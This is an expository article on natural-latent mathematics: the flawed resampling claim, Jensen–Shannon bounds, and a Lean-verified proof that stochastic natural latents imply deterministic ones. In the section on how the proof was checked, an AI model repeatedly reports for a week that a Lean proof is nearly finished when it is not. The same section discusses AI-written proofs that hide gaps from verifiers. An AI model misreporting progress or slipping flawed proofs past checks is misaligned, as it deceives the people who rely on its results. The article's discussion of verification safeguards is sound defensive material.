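Let m be the smallest positive value of P[x2|x1]. R's probability for a latent value λ is an average that includes the term P[x2|x1] P[λ|x2], so S's probability for λ is never more than 1/m times R's. When such a limit exists, comparing the formulas for KL and H² term by term gives KL ≤ (2 + ln(1/m)) H². Therefore

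I(Λ′;X2|X1) ≤ 9(2 + ln(1/m)) ε.

If m is 1%, the factor is about 59. For the blank copy, m is 2^(−1000) and the factor is more than 6,000. The factor has to grow roughly like this as m shrinks, because the error in the blank-copy example grows in proportion to the string's length. Neither the post nor its comments contain this bound, but both steps are short enough to check by hand.

### The chaining theorem

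Wentworth and Lorell also recovered a result about KL divergence itself. They call it chainability, and they proved it after some discussion with a language model. They resample from X1 first, but with the observables exchanged to match the notation above, the theorem is

KL(P ‖ R) ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(P ‖ S).

R is the result of imposing both redundancy conditions on P, one after the other. The theorem guarantees that the total cost of doing so is no more than the sum of the costs of imposing each one separately. The proof is short:

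```
KL(P ‖ R) = E log( P[Λ|X1,X2] / P[Λ|X1] ) + E log( P[Λ|X1] / R[Λ|X1] )
          = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ R)
          ≤ KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(P ‖ S)
```

The averages in the first line are over P. The second line holds because the last logarithm depends only on X1 and Λ, which have the same joint distribution under P and Q.

The third line uses the log-sum inequality, which states that for non-negative numbers a and b with a common index,

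Σ a log(a/b) ≥ (Σ a) log(Σ a / Σ b).

Fix values x1 and λ, and for each x2 let a = P[x2|x1] P[λ|x1,x2] and b = P[x2|x1] P[λ|x2]. Then Σ a is P[λ|x1], and Σ b is R's probability for λ given x1. If we sum both sides over λ and average over x1, the left side becomes KL(P ‖ S) and the right becomes KL(Q ‖ R).

#### Why the original claim stays false

The original claim concerns KL(S ‖ R), which measures how well R predicts the resampled latent. The chaining theorem instead bounds KL(P ‖ R), which measures how well R predicts the original latent.

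In the blank example, KL(S ‖ R) is much larger than KL(P ‖ R). When X1 is blank, so is Λ, and R gives this outcome a probability of 1%. Then log(P/R) is log 100 ≈ 6.6 bits, but this happens only 1% of the time, and KL(P ‖ R) is 0.081 bits in total. The resampled latent usually contains the string even when X1 is blank, and R gives that particular string a probability of about 2^(−1000). Then log(S/R) is about 1,000 bits, also 1% of the time, so KL(S ‖ R) is 9.9 bits.

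A commenter under Lorell's later post gave the same explanation in general terms. The assumptions bound an average over P, and combinations of observables and latent that are very rare under P can have almost no effect on that average. The conclusion is about an average over the resampled distribution, where those combinations can be common.

#### Other diagrams

Wentworth and Lorell first conjectured a similar result, with mediation instead of redundancy as the second condition imposed. A quick numerical test suggested that the resulting error is again at most the sum of the two separate errors. This follows from the theorem above by renaming the variables in the proof, because the three natural latent conditions are symmetric.

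They also hoped to chain arbitrarily many steps. This works too for the two redundancy conditions. The same decomposition shows that, after any sequence of them has been imposed on P, imposing one more raises the total error by at most that condition's own error. Alternating the two conditions for k steps therefore gives a total error of at most kε.

The most general version of the conjecture, for arbitrary Bayes nets, is false. Lorell found numerical counterexamples to it.

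### Measuring the errors differently

Soon after confirming the flaw, Wentworth and Lorell put more than 80% probability on it being fatal to a large part of their theory. The first alternative measure of error they considered compared only the predictions about the observables, by summing over the latent before taking the KL divergence. But a reply in the thread pointed out that the redundancy errors would then be zero for every latent, because imposing a redundancy condition never changes P[X1,X2]. Another commenter worried that a latent could have a small mediation error by this measure and still give bad predictions once an agent had learned the latent's value.

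On 31 October 2025 Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, proved a version of the claim with a different measure. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each of two distributions with their average:

JS(U ‖ V) = ½ KL(U ‖ W) + ½ KL(V ‖ W), where W = (U + V)/2.

Suppose we flip a fair coin to choose between U and V, then draw a sample from the chosen distribution. JS(U ‖ V) is the number of bits of information the sample gives about the coin, so it is at most 1 bit. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) describes the divergence as a standard tool in statistics, information theory and machine learning.

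#### Lorell's theorem

Let ε1, ε2 and ε_med be the Jensen–Shannon errors of Λ. These are JS(P ‖ Q), JS(P ‖ S) and JS(P ‖ M), where M is the product that the mediation diagram represents. If we draw Λ′ from X2, its errors are:

- zero for the condition X1 → X2 → Λ′,
- at most (2√ε2 + √ε1)² for the condition X2 → X1 → Λ′,
- at most (2√ε2 + √ε_med)² for mediation.

If all the original errors are at most ε, the new ones are at most 9ε, the same constant as in the original claim. The theorem also covers mediation, which the original claim did not. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simpler bound of 5(ε1 + ε2 + ε_med) on every error of Λ′.

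The proof takes the same route as step 3 above. The square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence is a metric, meaning that it is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Writing it as δ,

```
δ(S,R) ≤ δ(S,P) + δ(P,Q) + δ(Q,R)
       ≤ √ε2 + √ε1 + √ε2
```

The bound on δ(Q,R) follows from convexity, as before. For mediation, let M′ be the mediation product for Λ′. Then δ(S,M′) ≤ δ(S,P) + δ(P,M) + δ(M,M′). The last term depends only on the joint distributions of X1 and the latent under P and S. Discarding X2 cannot make P and S easier to tell apart, so δ(M,M′) is also at most √ε2.

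The argument depends on symmetry as much as on the triangle inequality, because it uses the divergence from S to P, while the assumptions are about the divergence from P to S. KL divergence is not symmetric, and in the blank example KL(S ‖ P) is infinite because S gives positive probability to combinations that never occur under P.

#### Objections and tests

Nobody in the comments challenged the proof, but several people discussed the choice of measure. One objected to treating the asymmetry of KL divergence as a defect. They argued that KL divergence measures how badly a false distribution models the true one, so anyone who wishes it were symmetric is probably using the wrong tool. Another replied that it isn't clear what this means for subjective probabilities, where neither distribution is the true one.

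A related comment defended KL divergence by arguing that natural latents are supposed to be abstractions that many different minds would converge on. Minds have a reason to prefer models with low KL divergence because it measures how much a model's errors worsen compression and prediction. Lorell concedes that the Jensen–Shannon divergence looks somewhat ad hoc and leaves open whether the rest of the theory should adopt it.

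Lorell also tested the bounds on three binary variables, by random sampling and by searching for violations, and found none. A commenter's search, using code written by a language model, also found none. A control run with the original KL claim did report counterexamples.

### What a bounded measure misses

The blank example, which broke the KL claim, is harmless under Jensen–Shannon divergence. The errors, in bits, are:

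| Measure | Redundancy error of Λ, from S | Redundancy error of Λ′, from R | Mediation error of Λ′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence | 0.081 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.015 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

The other errors are zero. By the Jensen–Shannon measure, the largest error falls, even though the resampled latent is the same in both rows and still reveals the whole string in most of the cases where X1 is blank. Those cases have a total probability of 1%, so they can add at most 0.01 bits to the redundancy error, however long the string is.

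The 1-bit limit on Jensen–Shannon divergence also changes what counts as a small error. Suppose both observables are the same string of 1,000 random bits. A constant latent explains none of their dependence, and its mediation error is 1,000 bits by KL divergence but just under 1 bit by Jensen–Shannon divergence. The 9ε guarantee becomes useless once ε reaches 1/9 of a bit, because no Jensen–Shannon error can exceed 1 bit.

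A small KL error guarantees a small Jensen–Shannon error, but the reverse is not true. JS(P ‖ Q) is at most half of KL(P ‖ Q), so if the original KL errors are at most ε, the Jensen–Shannon errors after resampling are at most 4.5ε. *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback–Leibler Divergences*, a paper on representation learning, derives a tight lower bound on KL divergence as a function of Jensen–Shannon divergence. KL divergence has no such upper bound in general, because a rare outcome can make it arbitrarily large while hardly affecting the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

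Unlike KL errors, Jensen–Shannon errors also do not add up over independent copies. The joint Jensen–Shannon error of all the copies cannot exceed 1 bit, so the average error per copy goes to zero as we add copies, however bad the latent is. The proof of the Gács–Körner theorem and the counterexample to maximal redunds both depend on errors adding up over copies. The proof that mediators determine redunds uses the chain rule for mutual information, which has no direct counterpart for Jensen–Shannon errors.

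## Does a stochastic natural latent guarantee a deterministic one?

For two observables with finitely many values, a stochastic natural latent guarantees a deterministic one whose errors are larger by at most a constant factor. David Lorell announced a machine-checked proof of this in August 2026. Its factor is 1771, which others have since greatly reduced, and it gives no practical way to construct the deterministic latent. Wentworth and Lorell had published a proof with a factor of 9 a year earlier, but it relied on the invalid claim that resampling a latent keeps its errors small.

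### The conjecture and its bounty

On 21 April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of the following conjecture. If a latent Λ over X1 and X2 has all three stochastic errors at most ε, then there is a latent Γ for which I(X1;X2|Γ), H(Γ|X1) and H(Γ|X2) are all at most roughly ε. An extra factor of 2 or 3 in the bounds would be good enough, and a counterexample might earn part of the prize. Wentworth and Lorell preferred to work with deterministic latents, which are simpler, and if the conjecture were true, they would lose almost nothing by doing so.

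The bound had to shrink to zero along with ε, and it had to hold globally, for large ε as well as small. First-order and second-order approximations for small ε did not qualify unless someone could prove that they applied globally.

To prove a global bound of the form "at most K times", it is enough to prove it for errors below some fixed threshold, because we can shrink the errors of any example without changing the ratio between them. Give each observable one extra value, "blank". With probability 1 − p both observables are blank, and otherwise we draw them from their original distribution. Each observable reveals whether the draw was blank, so a latent can record this without adding any error. The smallest achievable sum of errors is then exactly p times its original value, for both stochastic and deterministic latents. An approximation whose accuracy depends on the distribution, like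 the Taylor expansion in the resampling proof, does not give a fixed threshold.

### Rounding the bias of a coin

In the comments on the bounty, a reader tested the conjecture on 32 coins with five-bit labels from 00000 to 11111. The probability of heads rises in equal steps, from 0 for the first coin to 1 for the last. We pick a coin at random and toss it 200 times, then another 200 times. The observables are the two counts of heads, and the latent is the label.

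The label mediates exactly, but 200 tosses are too few to identify the coin. The biases of neighbouring coins differ by only 0.032, while the standard error of the frequency of heads is about 0.035 for a nearly fair coin. The uncertainty about the label is about 1.69 bits given one count and about 1.23 bits given both, so each stochastic redundancy error is about 0.46 bits, close to the half bit for a uniformly distributed bias.

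The reader suggested keeping only the first bit of the label, which shows whether the coin favours heads or tails. A bounty author replied that either count nearly determines this bit, but that the bit doesn't mediate. The table below shows how the errors change as Γ keeps more of the label's leading bits. All errors are in bits and come from a normal approximation, so the last digit is uncertain. Exchanging X1 and X2 leaves the errors unchanged.

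| Bits kept | I(X1;X2\|Γ) | I(Γ;X2\|X1) | H(Γ\|X1) | Stochastic sum | Deterministic sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.86 | 0 | 0 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2.02 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 1.59 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 2.15 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.69 | 0.92 | 3.37 |

Three bits give the smallest deterministic sum, a little under twice the smallest stochastic sum in the table.

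For a continuous bias and long batches, the best rounding of the bias gives a deterministic sum of about 1.47 bits, with steps about six standard errors wide. Rounding the frequency of heads in the first batch instead, with steps about five standard errors wide, lowers the sum to about 1.25 bits, because the first batch then determines Γ exactly. These figures don't depend on the length of the batches. A good compromise therefore exists for this family, even though H(Λ|X1) is infinite for the unrounded bias.

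#### From coins to latents in general

Several people in the comments tried to extend rounding to every latent. Each value λ gives a distribution over the observables, P[X|λ], and we can group values whose distributions are close. If Γ is the group, then

I(X1;X2|Γ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|Γ),

so mediation survives as long as the groups are narrow enough for the last term to be small. The hard part is to show that each observable nearly determines the group. Narrow groups have many boundaries between them, and X1 is a poor guide to Γ whenever Λ is close to a boundary. Nobody in the thread completed such a proof.

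Another commenter pointed to cases in which the latent has no finer detail to round away. Let Λ be a hidden fair bit, and let X1 and X2 be copies of it that are each wrong 10% of the time. With probability 44%, X2 equals X1, and otherwise its errors are independent of those in X1. The three stochastic errors of Λ are each about 0.09 bits. But H(Λ|X1) is 0.47 bits, and the only way to coarse-grain Λ is to replace it with a constant, which has a mediation error of 0.53 bits.

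A copy of X1 has only one error, H(X1|X2), which is also about 0.47 bits. All three latents therefore have an error more than five times the hidden bit's largest stochastic error. Someone else found that the latent "both copies are 1" lowers the factor to about 2.5, but that other distributions of the same kind still gave factors above 5.

The gap in this example is much smaller if we add the errors. The hidden bit's stochastic errors sum to 0.271 bits, and the deterministic errors for a copy of X1 sum to 0.471 bits, 1.74 times as much. All of the copy's error is in one condition, while the hidden bit's error is spread over three.

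### The August 2025 proof

Wentworth and Lorell's first proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, makes one redundancy error exactly zero and improves the latent as far as possible. It then shows that merging can remove any noise that remains. The proof assumes that every combination of values has positive probability.

The resampling step draws Λ′ from X2 alone, so I(Λ′;X1|X2) = 0. If the resampling claim were true, the other redundancy error would stay below 9ε. The mediation error would also stay below 9ε, because redrawing Λ from X2 while keeping X1 gives the same joint distribution as redrawing X1 from X2 while keeping Λ. In the second description, X1 acts as the latent, and the mediation condition becomes one of its redundancy conditions.

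A latent is Pareto-optimal if no other latent improves on one of its errors without making another worse. The proof replaces Λ′ with a Pareto-optimal latent that is at least as good on all three errors. The second redundancy error was zero for Λ′, so it is still zero. The proof then treats the new latent as minimizing a weighted sum of the three errors, with weight *a* on the mediation error and *b* on the first redundancy error.

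**Differentiate.** At a minimum, no small change to P[λ|x1,x2] can reduce the weighted sum. When the second redundancy error is zero, this requires that, for every λ with P[λ|x2] > 0,

```
a log( P[λ] / P[λ|x1] ) + b log( P[λ|x2] / P[λ|x1] ) = t(x1,x2)
```

where t does not depend on λ. Now take two latent values, λ and λ′, that are both possible for the same x2, and subtract one equation from the other. The right-hand side disappears. On the left, x1 appears only in the ratio P[λ′|x1]/P[λ|x1], and x2 only in the ratio P[λ|x2]/P[λ′|x2]. A function of x1 and a function of x2 can have a constant sum only if each is constant. So the first ratio is the same for every x1, which means that P[X1|λ] = P[X1|λ′].

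The two latent values give the same distribution of X1, so merging them loses no information about X1. Because we draw the latent from X2 alone, the mediation error equals I(X1;X2) − I(X1;Λ), and the merger leaves it unchanged. Merging can't increase either redundancy error. Once we have made every such merger, the resulting latent Γ is a function of X2, so H(Γ|X1) = I(Γ;X2|X1). The errors would be at most 9ε for mediation, 9ε for the first deterministic redundancy condition, and zero for the second.

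The proof doesn't specify which values to merge, because it only shows that a suitable Pareto-optimal latent exists.

#### What survives

Without the resampling claim, nothing guarantees that the starting latent Λ′ has small errors. A reply under the post had already called the resampling step "load bearing". In numerical experiments, the latents that minimized the errors often lacked the structure that makes the mergers possible.

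The optimization step also has a gap. Every Pareto-optimal latent minimizes some weighted sum, because the region of tension is convex. But all the weight might be on the error that is already zero, in which case *a* and *b* are both zero and the equation above is trivial.

This can happen with simple observables. Let X1 be a fair bit, let X2 be a copy of X1 that is wrong 10% of the time, and let Λ be a copy of X2 that is wrong 5% of the time. We draw Λ from X2 alone, so its second redundancy error is zero. Its mediation error is 0.115 bits and its first redundancy error is 0.298 bits. According to the argument, we could improve Λ until merging its values gave a function of X2 with errors no larger than these. But X2 is a single bit, so its only functions are a constant, whose mediation error of 0.531 bits exceeds 0.115, and a copy of X2, whose first redundancy error of 0.469 bits exceeds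 0.298.

This happens because if Λ depends slightly on X1, the error that was zero grows only with the square of the change, while a weighted sum of the other two can fall in direct proportion to the change. So no weighted sum that includes the other errors has its minimum here. The comments on the post do not mention this gap, but anyone can check the example by hand. The example shows that even a valid resampling theorem would not have completed the proof.

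The last two steps still prove a narrower result. If a latent has one redundancy error of exactly zero and minimizes a weighted sum that gives some weight to the other errors, we can merge it into a deterministic latent without increasing the error. The theorem about resampling under Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't restore the rest, because the merging argument is about KL errors.

### Attempts to compare with the simplest latents

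After finding the flaw, Alfred and Jeremy described their own attempts at a proof in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. Their numerical searches supported the conjecture, and they nearly proved it for two observables that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability.

One approach was to consider only three deterministic latents, namely a constant, a copy of X1 and a copy of X2. Their total errors are I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) respectively, so the best of them has a total error equal to the smallest of these quantities. If the total error of every stochastic latent were at least some fixed fraction of that minimum, the conjecture would follow.

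A commenter showed that the three simple latents aren't enough in general. Let each observable be a string of 2k random bits, with the first k bits the same in both strings and the rest independent. The shared half is an exact deterministic natural latent. But I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1) are all k bits, so the three simple latents can be arbitrarily bad as k grows, even though a perfect one exists. A general proof therefore needs a latent chosen to suit the distribution.

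Alfred and Jeremy also tried writing a stochastic latent as a random mixture of deterministic ones. KL divergence is convex, so the redundancy error of the mixture is at most the average error of its parts. They needed a bound in the other direction, to show that a mixture can't be much better than its parts. The inequalities they tried gave a factor that could grow without limit. They guessed an automated theorem prover might solve the problem within a year or two, and it was solved in seven months.

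### The theorem of August 2026

Lorell announced the new result on 11 August 2026. There is a constant C such that, for any X1 and X2 with finitely many values, some function Γ of the pair (X1,X2) satisfies

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C [ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X2|X1) + I(Λ;X1|X2) ]

for every latent Λ. The first proof gave C = 1771.

C doesn't depend on the distribution or on the number of values. The results on exact latents already imply that some factor works for any single distribution. If the distribution has an exact natural latent, both sides can be zero. Otherwise, the best stochastic sum is positive, and dividing the best deterministic sum by it gives a factor. But under those results alone, the factor could grow without limit from one distribution to another. The theorem rules this out, so if a sequence of distributions has stochastic natural latents with errors approaching zero,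 it also has deterministic ones whose errors approach zero at least proportionally fast.

It also implies the conjecture in its original form, though with a large constant. If the three stochastic errors are each at most ε, their sum is at most 3ε, so each deterministic error is at most 3Cε, or 5,313ε.

This factor is so large that the bound is of little use for ordinary examples. The best stochastic sum for the 32 coins is at most 0.83 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic sum below about 1,500 bits, but a constant latent already achieves 2.86 bits. Guaranteeing a deterministic sum of 0.1 bits would require a stochastic sum below 0.00006 bits.

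The restriction to finitely many values is mild. Suppose X1 and X2 are continuous but have finite mutual information, such as two correlated normal variables. For any positive δ, we can round them finely enough to lose at most δ bits of their mutual information. By the chain rule, rounding raises each redundancy error of Λ by at most δ, and returning to the unrounded observables raises the mediation error of Γ by at most δ. So if the errors of Λ sum to s, there is a deterministic latent whose errors sum to at most C(s + 2δ) + δ.

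The theorem does not give a method for constructing Γ. For a small table we can try every grouping of the possible cells, but a four-by-four table with no empty cells has more than 10 billion groupings. Lorell listed a constructive proof among the results he most wanted next.

### Why the theorem adds the errors together

One commenter disliked using the sum of the errors and wanted a theorem about each error separately. Their theorem would require the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one, with redundancy errors at most a constant factor larger than the stochastic latent's.

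That version is false, and a language model, Claude Opus 5, supplied a counterexample in the comments. Let X1 be a fair bit and let X2 be a copy that is wrong with probability q. Let Λ be a copy of X1 with probability r, and blank otherwise. Then

- I(X1;X2|Λ) = (1 − r) I(X1;X2), since the observables are dependent only when Λ is blank,
- I(Λ;X1|X2) = r h(q), where h is the entropy of a biased coin,
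- I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0.

A constant latent has a mediation error of I(X1;X2), which is slightly too large, so Γ cannot be constant. The four cells of the table form a ring in which neighbours share a row or a column. Since Γ varies, it must change at least twice around the ring, and each change adds h(q)/2 to the redundancy errors. These errors therefore total at least h(q), which is 1/r times the stochastic total. This factor is 100 when r = 0.01, and it grows without limit as r shrinks.

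The failure depends on the exact limit on mediation error. If we allow Γ any fixed amount of extra mediation error, the constant is acceptable once r is small enough. The constant's sum of errors is also almost as low as Λ's. For q = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the sums are 0.531 bits for the constant and 0.530 for Λ.

If one kind of error matters more than the other, we can multiply the mediation errors on both sides by a weight w, and the theorem's inequality still holds with C multiplied by w or 1/w, whichever is larger. The sum form alone does not determine whether one constant would work for every weight.

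### How the proof was produced and checked

Lorell spent about a month experimenting with ways to use language models to search for a proof. The models wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains definitions, a statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, gives the kernel's length as a couple of thousand lines of code. Mistakes in the programs that search for the proof don't make the result less reliable, because the kernel checks their output.

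This matters because the problem has a history of flawed proofs. Wentworth and Lorell overlooked an error in their 2025 proof. In 2026, another researcher spent about two weeks prompting Anthropic's Fable model to prove the conjecture. The model produced a purported proof of a similar result with a large constant, after finding and fixing flaws in its own argument dozens of times. The researcher then asked for a Lean version, but gave up after a week of repeated reports that it was nearly finished.

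A successful Lean build does not fully protect against flawed proofs. Lean's official reference manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain accidental mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For instance, an author can leave a gap with the keyword `sorry`, and a later theorem that relies on the gap can still appear proved in the editor. Listing the axioms behind the theorem in Lean exposes the gap. A sound proof should normally use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

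The manual's strictest check uses Lean's *Comparator*, a program that checks proofs from untrusted sources. The user writes the statement in one file, without a proof, and the other party supplies a second file with the same statement and its proof. The program builds the second file in isolation from the rest of the computer and rechecks the exported proof with the kernel. If the check succeeds, the second file proves the statement in the first and uses only the axioms that the user permits.

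The August theorem passed this check. Before Lorell's announcement, a researcher had independently written a formal statement of the conjecture without AI. They connected Lorell's proof to their statement with a little extra code and ran the result through Comparator, so they didn't have to trust any text written by a language model.

### Could the machine have proved the wrong theorem?

Another commenter worried that the models might have proved something other than what Lorell intended. The commenter had seen this happen even with simple proofs. The kernel can't detect this, because it checks the proof only against the formal statement. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the example of a theorem that appears to show that primes are odd, but assumes that a number is both prime and equal to 4. No number meets both assumptions, so the theorem is valid but gives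 no information about primes.

Small changes would make the natural latents theorem nearly worthless too:

- If C could depend on the distribution, the theorem would follow from what was already known about exact latents.
- If Λ had to be a function of the observables, we could take C = 1 and let Γ be the best such Λ, because the stochastic and deterministic errors of a function are equal.
- If the definitions of the errors were wrong, the inequality could hold for irrelevant reasons.

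The last risk comes from Lean's library, which sets both log 0 and division by zero to 0. A careless definition of KL divergence could therefore give a finite number where the true value is infinite. This does not affect the three natural latent errors, because the product that each diagram represents is positive wherever the joint distribution is.

The separately written statement best addresses the worry. To go unnoticed, a mistake would have to appear in both versions or in the shared understanding of what the conjecture says. The statement is also far easier to review than the proof, since a reviewer has to check only finite sums, logarithms and the order of "there is" and "for every". Another reader examined Lorell's definitions and thought they looked correct.

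Someone else had asked two language models to look for exploits in the proof and compare its statement with the theorem, and they found no problem. A reply warned that a model reading machine-written text may adopt the same way of thinking as the model that wrote it. The Comparator check doesn't have this weakness, but it still relies on Lean's logic and kernel, on Comparator and the isolation it uses, and on the first file stating the theorem correctly.

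#### A proof that people can read

Lorell did not publish a prose version of the original proof and said he had not studied its details closely. Alexis Olson later combined work by several people into one Lean proof with a much smaller constant. That proof comes with a blueprint, which lays out its lemmas and how they depend on one another. Olson has also published a written proof for observables with two values each. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a paper on the general theorem.

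A reader asked Lorell why such a simple statement had no common-sense proof. They suggested that mathematicians might be missing an intermediate theory that would make the proof short, or that the conjecture might be unnatural. Lorell had no answer, but hoped a simpler proof would provide one. Another participant expected little insight from proofs with large constants. If the true value of C is close to 2, a proof that only establishes the result for C = 500 probably relies on estimates that have little to do with why the theorem is true.

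## How much larger must the deterministic error be?

For some observables, the best deterministic sum of errors is nearly twice the best stochastic sum. An example with two fair bits shows by direct calculation that C is at least 1.81. If two bounds reported in August 2026 are both right, C lies between 1.948 and 96.

### Latents that are always available

A constant, a copy of X1 or a copy of X2 can always serve as the latent, so the best deterministic sum is at most the smallest of I(X1;X2), H(X1|X2) and H(X2|X1). It can be far below all three, as in the earlier example of strings that share half their bits.

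Other deterministic latents are functions of the pair (X1,X2), and their redundancy errors have a limit too. If Γ is such a function, then

H(Γ|X1) ≤ H(X2|X1),

because for someone who knows X1, the only remaining uncertainty about Γ comes from X2. Harwood proved this bound by expanding H(X1,X2,Γ) in two ways. In their joint post, Alfred and Jeremy add that the mediation error of such a function is at most I(X1;X2), but this is a mistake. If X1 and X2 are independent fair bits and Γ records whether they differ, then I(X1;X2) is zero, but the mediation error is 1 bit.

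### One noisy bit

Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it that is wrong with probability q = 0.11. We choose this value because the binary entropy h(q) is then almost exactly half a bit, so a constant latent and a latent that copies one of the bits have almost the same error.

By the ring argument in the previous section, every function of the pair except a constant has redundancy errors of at least h(q). So the best deterministic sum is the smaller of h(q) and 1 − h(q), which is 0.500 bits here.

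When X1 and X2 agree, the stochastic latent Λ equals their common value with probability 0.95 and the opposite value with probability 0.05. When they differ, Λ is a fair coin flip. The table compares Λ with several functions of X1 and X2, for which the stochastic and deterministic errors are equal.

| Latent | I(X1;X2\|Λ) | I(Λ;X2\|X1) | I(Λ;X1\|X2) | Stochastic sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
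| Constant | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Copy of X1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.009 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.509 |
| The pair (X1,X2) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Whether the bits differ | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 2.000 |
| Noisy common value, Λ | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.275 |

The ratio between the best deterministic sum and the sum for Λ is 0.500/0.275, or about 1.82.

We can check the errors of Λ by hand. Given X1, Λ matches it with probability 0.89 × 0.95 + 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.9005, so H(Λ|X1) = h(0.9005) ≈ 0.467. Given both observables, the remaining uncertainty about Λ is 0.89 h(0.95) + 0.11 ≈ 0.365. The difference, 0.103, is the redundancy error. If Λ were judged as a deterministic latent, each redundancy error would also include the 0.365 bits of noise, and the sum of its errors would rise to about 1.005 bits.

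The 5% noise accounts for much of the advantage. If Λ always equalled the common value when the bits agree, the mediation error would be only 0.005 bits, but each redundancy error would be 0.197 bits and the sum of all three errors 0.399 bits. Someone who sees only X1 doesn't know whether the bits agree. The noise makes Λ's distribution more similar in the two cases, so they learn less about Λ from X2. This nearly halves the redundancy errors and adds only 0.065 bits to the mediation error.

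### The best latent for two fair bits

Alfred and Jeremy studied this example for every value of q. In their numerical optima, the latent was always a fair coin flip when the observables differed. They fixed that feature and solved for the remaining probability, which is a root of a degree-six polynomial. They calculated the second derivatives and found that every small change to the latent increases the sum of errors. The ratio peaked at 1.81792.

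A formula for the sum makes their result easier to follow. For any latent over any two observables, the stochastic errors add up to

I(X1;X2) + 3I(X1,X2;Λ) − 2I(X1;Λ) − 2I(X2;Λ).

Each redundancy error is I(X1,X2;Λ) minus the information one observable gives about Λ. The mediation error is I(X1;X2) + I(X1,X2;Λ) − I(X1;Λ) − I(X2;Λ). Adding the three errors gives the formula.

For the noisy bit, let s be the probability that Λ equals the common value when the bits agree. The probability that Λ matches X1 is then a = (1−q)s + q/2, and the sum is

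1 − h(q) + 3(1−q)(1 − h(s)) − 4(1 − h(a)).

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives

3 log( s/(1−s) ) = 4 log( a/(1−a) ).

One solution is s = 1/2, which makes Λ pure noise and so no better than a constant. If we divide it out, what remains is a polynomial equation of degree six, as Alfred and Jeremy found. For q below 1/4 there is another solution, which we can write with a single parameter v between 0 and 1:

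```
(1−s)/s = v⁴
(1−a)/a = v³
q/(1−q) = 2v³ / ( (1 + v + v²)(1 + v⁴) )
```

At v ≈ 0.481, this gives q ≈ 0.110 and s ≈ 0.949, close to the latent in the example. The next table gives the best sums, in bits, for other values of q.

| q | Best deterministic sum | Best stochastic sum | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.067 | 1.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 0.198 | 1.44 |
| 0.11 | 0.500 | 0.275 | 1.82 |
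| 0.15 | 0.390 | 0.281 | 1.39 |
| 0.20 | 0.278 | 0.252 | 1.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 1.00 |

The ratio peaks where the best deterministic latent switches from a copy to a constant, because a compromise between the two is most useful there and only a stochastic latent can make a good one. From q = 1/4 upwards, noise gives no advantage. Harwood took this as a good sign for larger tables because it suggests that merging two nearly independent states adds no extra error.

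#### Ruling out every other latent

Alfred and Jeremy thought that their latent was also the global minimum, but they had not proved it. The missing step is fairly short. Let Q be the distribution of the observables given one value of the latent, and let Q1 and Q2 be the distributions of the single observables under Q. Then the formula above says that the sum of errors is I(X1;X2) plus the average over the latent's values of

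3KL(Q ‖ P) − 2KL(Q1 ‖ P1) − 2KL(Q2 ‖ P2).

For every latent, the average of Q[X1≠X2] must be q. We can therefore add any multiple of Q[X1≠X2] − q to this expression without changing the sum of errors. This replaces P in the first term with P̃, a noisy bit with a different error probability q̃, and adds a constant. The minimum of the new expression over all Q is then a lower bound on the sum of errors for every latent.

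A standard duality between KL divergence and exponential averages turns this minimum into a maximum:

```
min over Q of  3KL(Q ‖ P̃) − 2KL(Q1 ‖ P1) − 2KL(Q2 ‖ P2)
  = −3 log( max Ẽ[ f(X1) g(X2) ] )

where Ẽ is the average under P̃, and f and g are non-negative
functions with E f(X1)^(3/2) = E g(X2)^(3/2) = 1
```

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, we can take f and g to be the same function. The only unknown left is the ratio f(1)/f(0), which we call v². At a maximum,

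(v − 1)( q̃v² − (1 − 2q̃)v + q̃ ) = 0.

If q̃ is below 1/4, the second factor has two positive roots, v and 1/v, which give the maximum. We choose q̃ = v/(1+v)², where v is the value that the formulas above give for q. The two minimizing distributions are then P[X1,X2|Λ=0] and P[X1,X2|Λ=1] for the noisy common value, so no latent has a smaller sum. If q is at least 1/4, we take q̃ = q. The only positive root is then v = 1, and the constant latent is optimal.

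This completes the proof that a universal constant exists for two fair bits. Finding the peak of 1.818 still takes a numerical calculation, but only of an explicit function of one variable. The final step of the proof does not appear to have been published, so it has not had independent review.

### Searches over larger tables

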